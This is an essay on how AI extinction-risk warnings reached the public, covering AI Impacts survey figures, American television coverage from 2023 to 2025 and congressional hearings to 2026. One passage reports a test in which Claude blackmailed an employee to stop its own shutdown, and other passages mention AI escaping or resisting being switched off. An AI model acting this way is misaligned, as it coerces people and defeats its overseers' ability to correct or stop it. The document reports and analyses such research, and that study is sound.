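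AI Impacts repeated these questions in 2023 and added a version with a time limit. The table combines its 2022 results with those in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which covers both surveys.

| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
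| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians look inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that different people answering the two questions might explain it. Most people also answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. In 2023, 47 per cent of one group and 51 per cent of the other gave at least 10 per cent, and that four-point difference was enough to double the median.

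### How the line changed

On NBC Nightly News, the presenter Lester Holt described the survey result more accurately than Harris did. According to *Transcript*, which WilliamKiely (2023) posted on 23 March, Holt said that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction". This matches the question on overall impact, which far more people had answered. Raskin then asked Holt to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing, a comparison Harris had used in San Francisco.

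The line lost more of its qualifications as it spread:

- In March, Harris and Raskin wrote a New York Times article with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in which they attributed the finding to over 700 academics and researchers. That was roughly the number who took the survey, not the number who answered the question.
- In April, Max Tegmark wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, in a passage that Futurism quotes. He had dropped the failure of control.
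- The same month, BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* Extinct left the 10 per cent out of its headline.
- On 8 May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* attributed the view to half of the researchers that Harris and Raskin "spoke to", which turned a survey into a set of conversations.

Of these four versions, only the New York Times article mentioned disempowerment as well as extinction. The phrase "half of AI researchers" also implies the whole field, but AI Impacts had heard from 17 per cent of the people it contacted at two conferences.

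### The argument about response rates

Sundin, who edits an optimistic news site, objected most strongly to the control question's response rate of only 4 per cent. Weiss-Blatt made much the same complaint and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had also counted the 81 people.

The 4 per cent figure is misleading because most respondents never saw the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to similar complaints about the 2023 survey by pointing out that AI Impacts chose at random who would get each question. A random group of 162 can represent 738 respondents fairly well, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a result of 50 per cent. The much larger group that answered the question on overall impact gave nearly the same result, 48 per cent.

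The more serious problem is that 83 per cent of the researchers contacted didn't reply. If they were less worried than those who did, the share of all researchers who would give 10 per cent or more could be much lower than half. For example, if only a quarter of the non-respondents would have given that answer, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.17 × 50 + 0.83 × 25, or about 29 per cent.

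Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation to the 2023 survey described its subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants and sent reminders so that it would hear from more than just enthusiasts. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction.

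This evidence is from 2023, and the 2022 survey was weaker in that only 73 per cent of respondents finished it, against 95 per cent the following year. Of the 738 people who started the 2022 survey, 559 answered the question on overall impact, and about 268 of those put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. In the worst case, where everyone who did not answer would have given a lower figure, the share would fall from 48 to 36 per cent.

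AI Impacts addressed the complaint about sample size in its 2023 survey, writing to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues and receiving 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of those who answered put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more. On the question about overall impact, that share fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

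Weiss-Blatt had also pointed out that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published both surveys in October 2025. Grace ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 described its results as "coming soon".

### Complaints about the questions

Other critics objected to the questions themselves, which a larger sample couldn't fix. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that human-level AI would exist. His refusal is an example of the bias Grace was trying to measure. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 answered, and two gave similar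 reasons.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that AI Impacts asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. The question was vague, but one limited to a single mechanism would have missed people worried about another. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts hadn't contacted authors at the main AI ethics conferences.

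Several critics were suspicious of AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often worries about extinction from AI. These links are a good reason to check the methods, but they don't show which way any answer is wrong. Grace replies that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias, and that such funding was easy to find without having to please anyone.

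She concedes that the forecasts varied so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, and that they changed with the wording of the question. She also accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because some respondents had other disasters in mind. She thinks the survey is valuable mainly because it disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The aeroplane comparison made this evidence of worry look like an engineering estimate. Aircraft engineers have a finished design, test results and records of earlier crashes. Sundin compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. He was right that the respondents had no such records, but passengers would also worry about an aircraft that nobody understood. The aeroplane comparison also leaves out the possible benefits of AI. Respondents in 2022 gave an extremely good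 outcome an average probability of 24 per cent, against 14 per cent for an extremely bad one. A patient choosing a risky operation would be a closer comparison, although the patient can refuse and most people have no say in what AI companies build.

### Surveys that point elsewhere

In another survey, in 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked computational linguistics researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36 per cent agreed. That is lower than the half Harris cited, but the question covered only this century and didn't ask for a probability, so someone who put the risk at 10 per cent could reasonably have answered either way.

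The contrast was sharper in a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent of answers mentioned existential risk, while 4 per cent mentioned alignment and control, 2 per cent advanced AI and 1 per cent disempowerment. Together, these last four categories made up at most about 10 per cent of answers.

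But a researcher could give AI a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. That person would count towards both Harris's half and the 97 per cent who didn't name existential risk. The order of concerns was similar in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where respondents rated 11 scenarios. False information came top, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but when asked for the probability of extinction they have to consider it, even if they had hardly thought about it before. The London survey also had a response rate of 4 per cent, according to Grace, so it can't settle what most researchers believe either.

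Asking for a percentage may also raise the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates read the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered with a percentage. Grace doubts that the AI researchers made the same mistake, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5.

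Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard of people who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, using a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

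## Extinction risk on news and cable programmes, 2023 to 2025

NBC's report on the researcher survey was an early example of a story that American television ran many times from the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had given producers a reason to cover AI, and eminent people were willing to say on camera that AI might kill everyone. Most programmes reported the warning and someone's reaction to it, but spent much less time on how this could happen.

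The table compares four broadcasts. Three have full transcripts: the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), CNN's *A.I. and the Future of Humanity* (2023) and PBS News Hour's *Experts debate level of threat AI advances pose to humanity* (2024). Details of the fourth, Tucker Carlson's interview with Elon Musk, come from news reports.

| Broadcast | Who gave the warning | Time on the warning | Who doubted it | Pictures and films | How the harm would happen |
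|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House briefing, 30 March 2023 | A Fox News reporter, quoting an expert he didn't name | 1 min 29 s | Nobody argued, but the room laughed | The briefing room | Not explained |
| *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, 17 and 18 April 2023 | Elon Musk | Part of two one-hour shows | Nobody | A face-to-face interview | AI manipulates opinion, or people can't turn it off |
| CNN, 3 December 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | About 5 minutes near the start of an hour, and a few at the end | Alex Wang, head of Scale AI | A driverless taxi, a fake presenter, mentions of *The Terminator* and *WALL-E* | AI pursues a badly chosen goal |
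| PBS, 23 August 2024 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a clip of Geoffrey Hinton | Most of 7 min 17 s | Jerry Kaplan, Reid Hoffman | A clip from *The Terminator*, an avatar, a talking robot | AI seeks independence and people die as a side effect |

### A question at the White House

On 29 March 2023 TIME published an article by Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. He was far more pessimistic than the TED speakers. He argued that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone would most likely die, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt.

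At the next day's briefing, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He then said an expert from the Institute thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and the reporters laughed. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was.

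Jean-Pierre said that the government had a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times in the exchange. According to time stamps published by Roll Call (2023), she and Doocy discussed AI for two and a half minutes and extinction for 89 seconds. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the journalist Evan Gershkovich. The Independent's report was headlined *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

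Doocy named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, and he left out the reasoning. He also changed the claim slightly by omitting Yudkowsky's condition that somebody build the machine. Still, he got the subject onto the White House record when few political reporters would have raised it.

### Musk on Fox News

Carlson had far more time and a large audience. His show averaged 3.3 million viewers in March, the most in cable news, according to Fox News (2023). The second part of the Musk interview drew 3.223 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tucker Carlson’s final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games* (2023). The first part must have drawn between 2.646 million and 3.223 million, the range for that week's five editions. *60 Minutes* had 7.414 million viewers the same week.

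Musk gave his warning in general terms. Duffy and Maruf report in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’* that he said AI had the potential to destroy civilisation and that the probability, however small one thought it, was "non-trivial". He also used a comparison familiar from TED talks. According to the Observer-Reporter, he said that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than humans but less intelligent, and asked what would happen when something vastly smarter than the smartest person came along.

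Carlson could see the fun in a program that writes songs and college papers, but he then asked Musk to be "more precise" about the danger, according to the Western Standard. Musk answered that a superintelligent AI could write very persuasively, keep working out what persuades people and manipulate opinion on social networks. "How would we even know?" he asked, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity*.

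That is a plausible danger to elections, but it doesn't explain how civilisation would end. Carlson also asked whether AI could reach a point where nobody could turn it off, and Musk replied "absolutely", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) reports that Musk wanted the government to be able to cut the power to data centres in case the administrators' passwords stopped working. He said there was no need to blow up the data centres, probably an allusion to Yudkowsky, who had written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue one. The reports of the interview give no reason why a machine would interfere with the passwords, though Russell's short argument that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it has been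 switched off would have supplied one.

Musk offered his own product as a remedy, announcing "TruthGPT", a chatbot that would try to understand the universe. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he says that such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". This is a weak guarantee, because biologists find mice interesting and still keep them in cages, and a machine trying to understand the universe would have the usual reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) noted that he had called for a halt to AI development weeks earlier.

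Carlson moved the story further from extinction. On *Fox & Friends* he said the "deeper problem" was that AI would control our understanding of reality dishonestly, rather than that it would become autonomous and enslave us. Musk had complained that programmers were training chatbots to lie, and Carlson presented this as a left-wing attack on democracy. His viewers therefore heard about threats to both the species and their politics in the same interview, and the political threat was easier to picture.

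According to Futurism, Musk also said that Google co-founder Larry Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible and had called Musk a "speciesist", and that these talks led him to co-found OpenAI. The programme presented only Musk's side of the quarrel.

### The extinction statement and CNN's hour

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was 22 words long, so a newsreader could read it in full in about ten seconds. Its brevity helped people who disagreed about the details to sign it, but it included no mechanism for presenters to explain and no policy for them to discuss. After May a presenter could attribute the fear to the people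 building the technology, which made it harder to dismiss as a joke. Even so, neither CNN's report in December nor the PBS report the following year quoted the statement, and CNN mentioned the March letter instead.

CNN's report, an edition of *The Whole Story with Anderson Cooper*, opened with an AI-generated Cooper that an 18-year-old student had made with freely available tools. The correspondent, Nick Watt, then rode in a driverless taxi and asked whether AI would save us or kill us.

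He introduced the mechanism well, saying that AI might go rogue in the style of *The Terminator* but that people were more likely to program it badly. Russell gave the example of a machine whose goal is to fix climate change, which notices that humans cause it and decides that the easiest way is to end the human race. The example took 37 words, or about 15 seconds at a normal speaking pace.

The example shows how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, but many viewers will have thought that somebody would switch the machine off or word the instruction better. Russell had answered both objections at TED and after his Reith Lectures, but CNN's hour-long programme included neither answer. Most of it was about deepfakes, film dubbing, nuclear fusion, a paralysed man who could walk with the help of brain and spinal implants, mind-reading and military robots. Watt also asked the curator of an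 Amsterdam gallery of AI art whether AI would destroy us, and the curator said, "It doesn't want to."

Near the end, Watt described the people in *WALL-E*, a cartoon about a fully automated future, as useless and bloated. Russell said he had brought together economists, AI researchers and science fiction writers to imagine a better future for people whose work machines could do, but they had failed. *WALL-E* illustrates this passive loss of control, which Russell had discussed on the BBC, better than *The Terminator* illustrates the active kind.

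### Killer robots on screen

CNN used *The Terminator* to mean several things. In a live trailer before the programme, Watt said that the danger was "not just 'Terminator' in the future", and gave the example of interference in the next election. In the report, CNN first used the film to mean a machine that escapes control, and later to mean drones that select and kill people without a human decision. Such drones obey whoever launches them. A viewer who relied only on the film could easily have thought that a ban on autonomous weapons would deal with both problems.

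Paul Solman's PBS report showed a clip in which a character says that a new order of intelligence "decided our fate in a microsecond". Solman also mentioned *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave us the word "robot", and said that for over a century people had imagined robots becoming sentient and destroying us. He noted that the *Terminator* series had set its Judgment Day in 1997.

These references accurately reflect where most viewers' ideas come from, and they give producers something to show. But they make the warning look like an old story that keeps failing to come true, even though a screenwriter's date was never a forecast. The argument for existential risk also doesn't depend on a machine being sentient.

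### One believer and two doubters

Solman let Yudkowsky explain more of his argument than most guests get to. Yudkowsky said that a machine smarter than humanity would want independence from us, because it wouldn't want to run on electricity that humans have to generate. People would then die as "collateral damage to its own expansion". He expected the leaders of the top three companies to prefer not to wipe out humanity, but said the companies wouldn't stop because their leaders felt they had to stay ahead of competitors.

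The first doubter was Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert at Stanford, who said of the machines, "They don't want anything." He found people using AI to make super-viruses or drones much more frightening than AI acting by itself. Kaplan's reply rebuts the idea of a robot that resents its makers, but not the idea of a system that protects itself because it can't finish a task once it is off. Yudkowsky had said "want", however, and the report left out the reasoning that would have explained what he meant. Solman edited separate interviews together, so neither man could correct the other.

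CNN's doubter, Wang, said even less. He mentioned "the narrative that we'll be subjugated" to AI and said he didn't believe it at all, but gave no reason. Pairing a believer with a doubter looks fair, and viewers learn that experts disagree, but they don't learn why unless someone answers a particular step of the argument. Otherwise, viewers have to choose between the two people by their manner and job titles.

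Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, argued that humanity already faces existential risks including pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and that AI might reduce the total risk even if it added one of its own. He said he could see no other way to prevent future pandemics. The report should have given this argument more than its closing minute, because someone worried about extinction could accept it as a reason to build AI.

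### A score out of ten

Interviewers often end by asking for a number. Musk told Carlson only that the risk was "non-trivial", and nobody on CNN's hour-long programme gave a percentage. Solman asked for a rating of the existential threat from 1 (no threat) to 10 (extinction). Hoffman's AI avatar said 3 or 4, Hoffman himself said 2, and a robot connected to ChatGPT said 3. Hoffman explained that the avatar was approximating what educated, reasonable people would want to hear. The robot's answer also came from a model trained on human writing, so it isn't evidence of how great the danger is.

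Solman told the robot that its rating of 3 meant roughly a 30 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. The robot replied that this wasn't a direct prediction. On Solman's scale, where 1 is no threat and 10 is extinction, a 3 is two-ninths of the way up, or about 22 per cent. But the scale doesn't clearly measure probability. A guest who said 5 might mean an even chance of extinction, or a near certainty of something half as bad.

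The confusion matters for Hoffman's argument. His rating of 2 would be about 11 per cent if it were a probability. If all the other risks in his portfolio came to 10 per cent, even an AI that eliminated every one of them would leave humanity slightly worse off. Hoffman probably meant a much smaller chance, in which case his argument could be right, but it depends on that probability, which the rating doesn't give.

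### Yudkowsky's book and *60 Minutes*, 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title was short enough for a television caption and, unlike Doocy's question, included the condition "if anyone builds it". Viewers still needed to be told that "it" meant superintelligence, not the chatbots on their phones. The book suited long podcasts better than short news interviews. In October, for example, Ezra Klein of the New York Times spent a whole episode pressing Yudkowsky on the steps of the argument.

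*60 Minutes* showed one of those steps in November 2025, when Cooper, who also worked for CBS, reported from Anthropic on an experiment with its model Claude. Researchers had put Claude in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Cooper reported that most of the leading models from other companies also resorted to blackmail in the test, and that Claude stopped doing so after Anthropic made changes.

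The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other options, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. It is still much better evidence than a film clip, because other researchers can repeat it. It also answers the claim that machines want nothing, because Claude acted to prevent its own shutdown whether or not it wanted anything.

### Present harms and commercial motives

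Critics had two main complaints about the warnings. The first was that they drew attention away from harm caused by algorithms. In an Associated Press story that Fortune ran in May 2023, Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made the second complaint, saying that talk of models launching nuclear weapons harmed practical work on policy.

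Bengio replied in the same story that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. The broadcasts give each side some support. Extinction took up only a small part of CNN's hour, and two guests discussed mental privacy and political deepfakes. At the White House, Doocy's questions led Jean-Pierre to mention the government's blueprint on AI and civil rights. But CNN had no segment on any of the harms Mitchell listed. It did cover the art gallery, so extinction was not the only other topic taking up airtime. Airtime also can't show whether viewers who worry about extinction care less about discrimination, which researchers have since tested with experiments.

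The other complaint was that the warnings served the companies, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and worth investing in. Musk's interview is the clearest example, because in it he announced a rival chatbot as the safe alternative. A study by the Reuters Institute at Oxford offers some broader support. Of 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets in 2018, nearly 60 per cent concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. However, the study covered written news and predates the extinction story.

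Cooper put the charge to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei replied that people could already verify some of what the company had reported about its models, and that the rest would depend on the future. Yudkowsky is harder to accuse of a commercial motive, since he had no product to sell and wanted to shut the industry down. People can also have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Wang, whose company sold data to AI developers, told CNN that too much regulation could damage decades of economic progress. Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and co-founded another AI company, Inflection, but PBS introduced him only as the founder of LinkedIn.

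## Televised congressional testimony, 2023 to 2026

Witnesses before Congress speak under oath to people who can write laws, and the cameras run throughout, unlike in news interviews, which presenters steer and editors cut. From May 2023, members of Congress heard repeated warnings that AI might kill or disempower everyone, and a few began giving the warning themselves. By early December 2026 none of the witnesses' main proposals for preventing this had become federal law.

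### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, testified with him, as did Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who had given a TED talk on its risks the month before. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice warning about disinformation and biased algorithms. He then revealed that software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and that ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

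The trick worked well on television because it had just fooled viewers at home. But it showed how easily someone could impersonate a senator, which is unrelated to losing control of AI.

Blumenthal soon came close to that subject by accident. In Justin Hendrix's transcript for Tech Policy Press (2023), he reads out Altman's 2015 blog statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, described that effect as his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

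Altman said he expected better jobs to replace those that AI took, and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond.

Altman's reply was about 190 words long. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He said this harm could happen in many ways but didn't describe any. He didn't mention extinction during the hearing, but two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

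News reports focused on the reply. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) quoted the "worst fear" line near the top, and Al Jazeera's *Five key takeaways from OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman's Senate hearing* used both memorable sentences, which together take about 13 seconds to say. In the full exchange, Altman avoids the question once and then avoids most of it again, so his reply looks less like a frank confession than it does in the clip alone. The clip leaves out Blumenthal's quotation, the only statement in the exchange that humanity might not survive.

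Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him in a way that "just doesn't communicate on the television screen". Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman thought they were right to spend most of the time on current risks, but wanted more discussion of what more capable systems would bring.

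### The proposal for a licence

Altman's main request was for government licences for the most powerful models. Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission from a commission. John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman named three:

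1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape.
3. Independent experts would audit the results.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman replied.

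Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred to define dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Regulators can estimate computing before training starts, but as methods improve, a dangerous model may need less of it, so they would have to lower the limit. Abilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, which would be too late if it could escape during training.

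Montgomery disagreed with the whole approach and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections. When Graham asked whether a new agency should regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Her objection applies even more strongly to existential risk, since a system that nobody can control is dangerous whatever its intended use. Bloomberg Government opened its coverage by reporting that both companies called for heavier regulation, without mentioning this dispute.

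Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, distrusted agencies because the industries they regulate tend to capture them. He suggested letting people sue instead. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade. Litigation is also a poor defence against extinction, because no one would survive to sue.

### How a hearing works as television

The chair invites most of the witnesses, usually after consulting the other party. Witnesses submit long written statements and read out short ones, so the cameras record only a fraction of their argument. Stuart Russell's written testimony in July 2023 filled about 20 pages, and his spoken version took a few minutes.

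Blumenthal gave each senator seven minutes for questions in May instead of the usual five, and 13 attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A full round would take an hour and a half. Most senators used their time on a subject of their own. Marsha Blackburn asked about songs in the style of Garth Brooks, and Amy Klobuchar asked about a made-up polling place. The questions were sensible, but few senators followed up on one another's, so it took another witness to press Altman on his fear. Graham gave Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare.

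After a hearing, each member's office publicises its own member, and the press releases from the offices of Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal contained little about extinction. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) put election integrity and company liability in its headline. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, issued after the July hearing, led with Blumenthal's warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it", but the first topic below that was election security.

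### July 2023: five senators and a fuller argument

Blumenthal held the July hearing on the 25th, with testimony from Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, who also gave many interviews that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) lists five senators present, compared with 13 in May. The July hearing drew much less attention, though there seems to be no published count of the news coverage. Its witnesses were less famous, and many senators were flying back to Washington that day.

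The later hearing contained far more about existential risk. In May, Blumenthal had taken a sentence about humanity's survival to be about jobs. He now spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and of a machine that resists being turned off. The extinction statement had appeared between the two hearings, so the May hearing may not have caused this change.

Amodei divided the risks into three periods. Bias and misinformation were already here, misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and autonomous systems might threaten humanity in the long term. He focused on the second period. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said some steps require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He expected that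 they might supply all of it within two to three years.

He acknowledged that this was an extrapolation. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give this kind of help. His timing was therefore about right as a prediction of the company's concern, but that concern doesn't show that a novice could carry out an attack.

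Bengio had shortened his estimate of when AI would reach human-level intelligence from decades or centuries to "a few years or decades". He gave the senators four things to regulate: who has access to a system, whether it is aligned, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect the world. If regulators could not ensure that a system was aligned, they could still reduce the danger by limiting access to it or disconnecting it from the internet. Because no regulation would be perfect, he also wanted secure laboratories to research defences against rogue AI.

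Russell described the problem of control as how humans can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He compared humanity's response to Turing's 1951 warning to answering an email from approaching aliens with an automatic out-of-office reply. Among other measures, he proposed a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

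Even so, Blumenthal's first question after these statements was about the 2024 election. Hawley then asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. The discussion later returned to the larger dangers often enough to surprise one observer. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began as a plan to collect a few quotations and grew into a partial transcript of the hearing.

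Some of the later discussion took place without cameras. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, ran a series of closed forums. His office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio among the speakers on risk, along with the head of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Former insiders, and Altman's return

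In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies. Hendrix's transcript (2024) lists Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman; William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer; David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California; and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. Toner told senators that many people inside the leading companies took seriously the possibility that their work could lead to literal human extinction. Saunders said that for long periods OpenAI's security had been weak enough for hundreds of its engineers to steal its most advanced models. His evidence was particularly useful because he knew from direct experience how easy the theft would be, which an outside expert could not have explained.

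Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, under its new Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. By then the discussion had moved from reining in AI to building it out, according to a news report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Altman now called it "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the new mood. He described Cruz as arguing that almost any regulation would turn America into the European Union and make it lose the race to China.

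A month later a House committee on competition with China questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the hearing that any country building superintelligence could lose control of it, and spoke of a race of "humanity against time". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz praises much of Clark's testimony but complains that he "constantly pulled back from the brink" and stressed lesser worries. Existential risk did come up at a hearing about China, but only because a witness raised it.

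Altman's reversal strengthens the charge that May 2023 was mainly a public relations success. The evening before that hearing, he dined with dozens of lawmakers, and Fortune (2023) reported that several were impressed. At the hearing, Dick Durbin called it historic because he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Asking for regulation impressed Durbin but put no burden on Altman unless Congress acted. Cory Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" because OpenAI had started as a non-profit and capped its investors' returns. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law.

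The charge that Altman wanted a licence to keep out competitors is less convincing. Marcus warned that rules could shut out small companies, but Altman had just raised that danger himself. He had asked for the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with lighter treatment for start-ups and open-source developers. Such a licence would mostly hinder rivals about to catch up.

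Others think the hearing mattered because it put the risk on record, and they are partly right. Bengio quoted Altman to the same subcommittee in July, though he changed "quite wrong" to "terribly wrong". But Altman himself had put very little on record. The useful testimony came from Amodei, Bengio, Russell and the former insiders, though fewer people watched it.

### The hearings and briefings of 2026

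Most formal hearings in 2026 still focused mainly on competition and the economy. In April, Toner testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing called "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation" (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She said AI companies were "deadly serious" both about building machines that outperform humans at everything and about not knowing whether they could control them. In June, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on "AI and the American Dream". Sarah Myers West's testimony, posted by the AI Now Institute (2026), discussed the risks to the economy both if AI was a bubble and if it wasn't.

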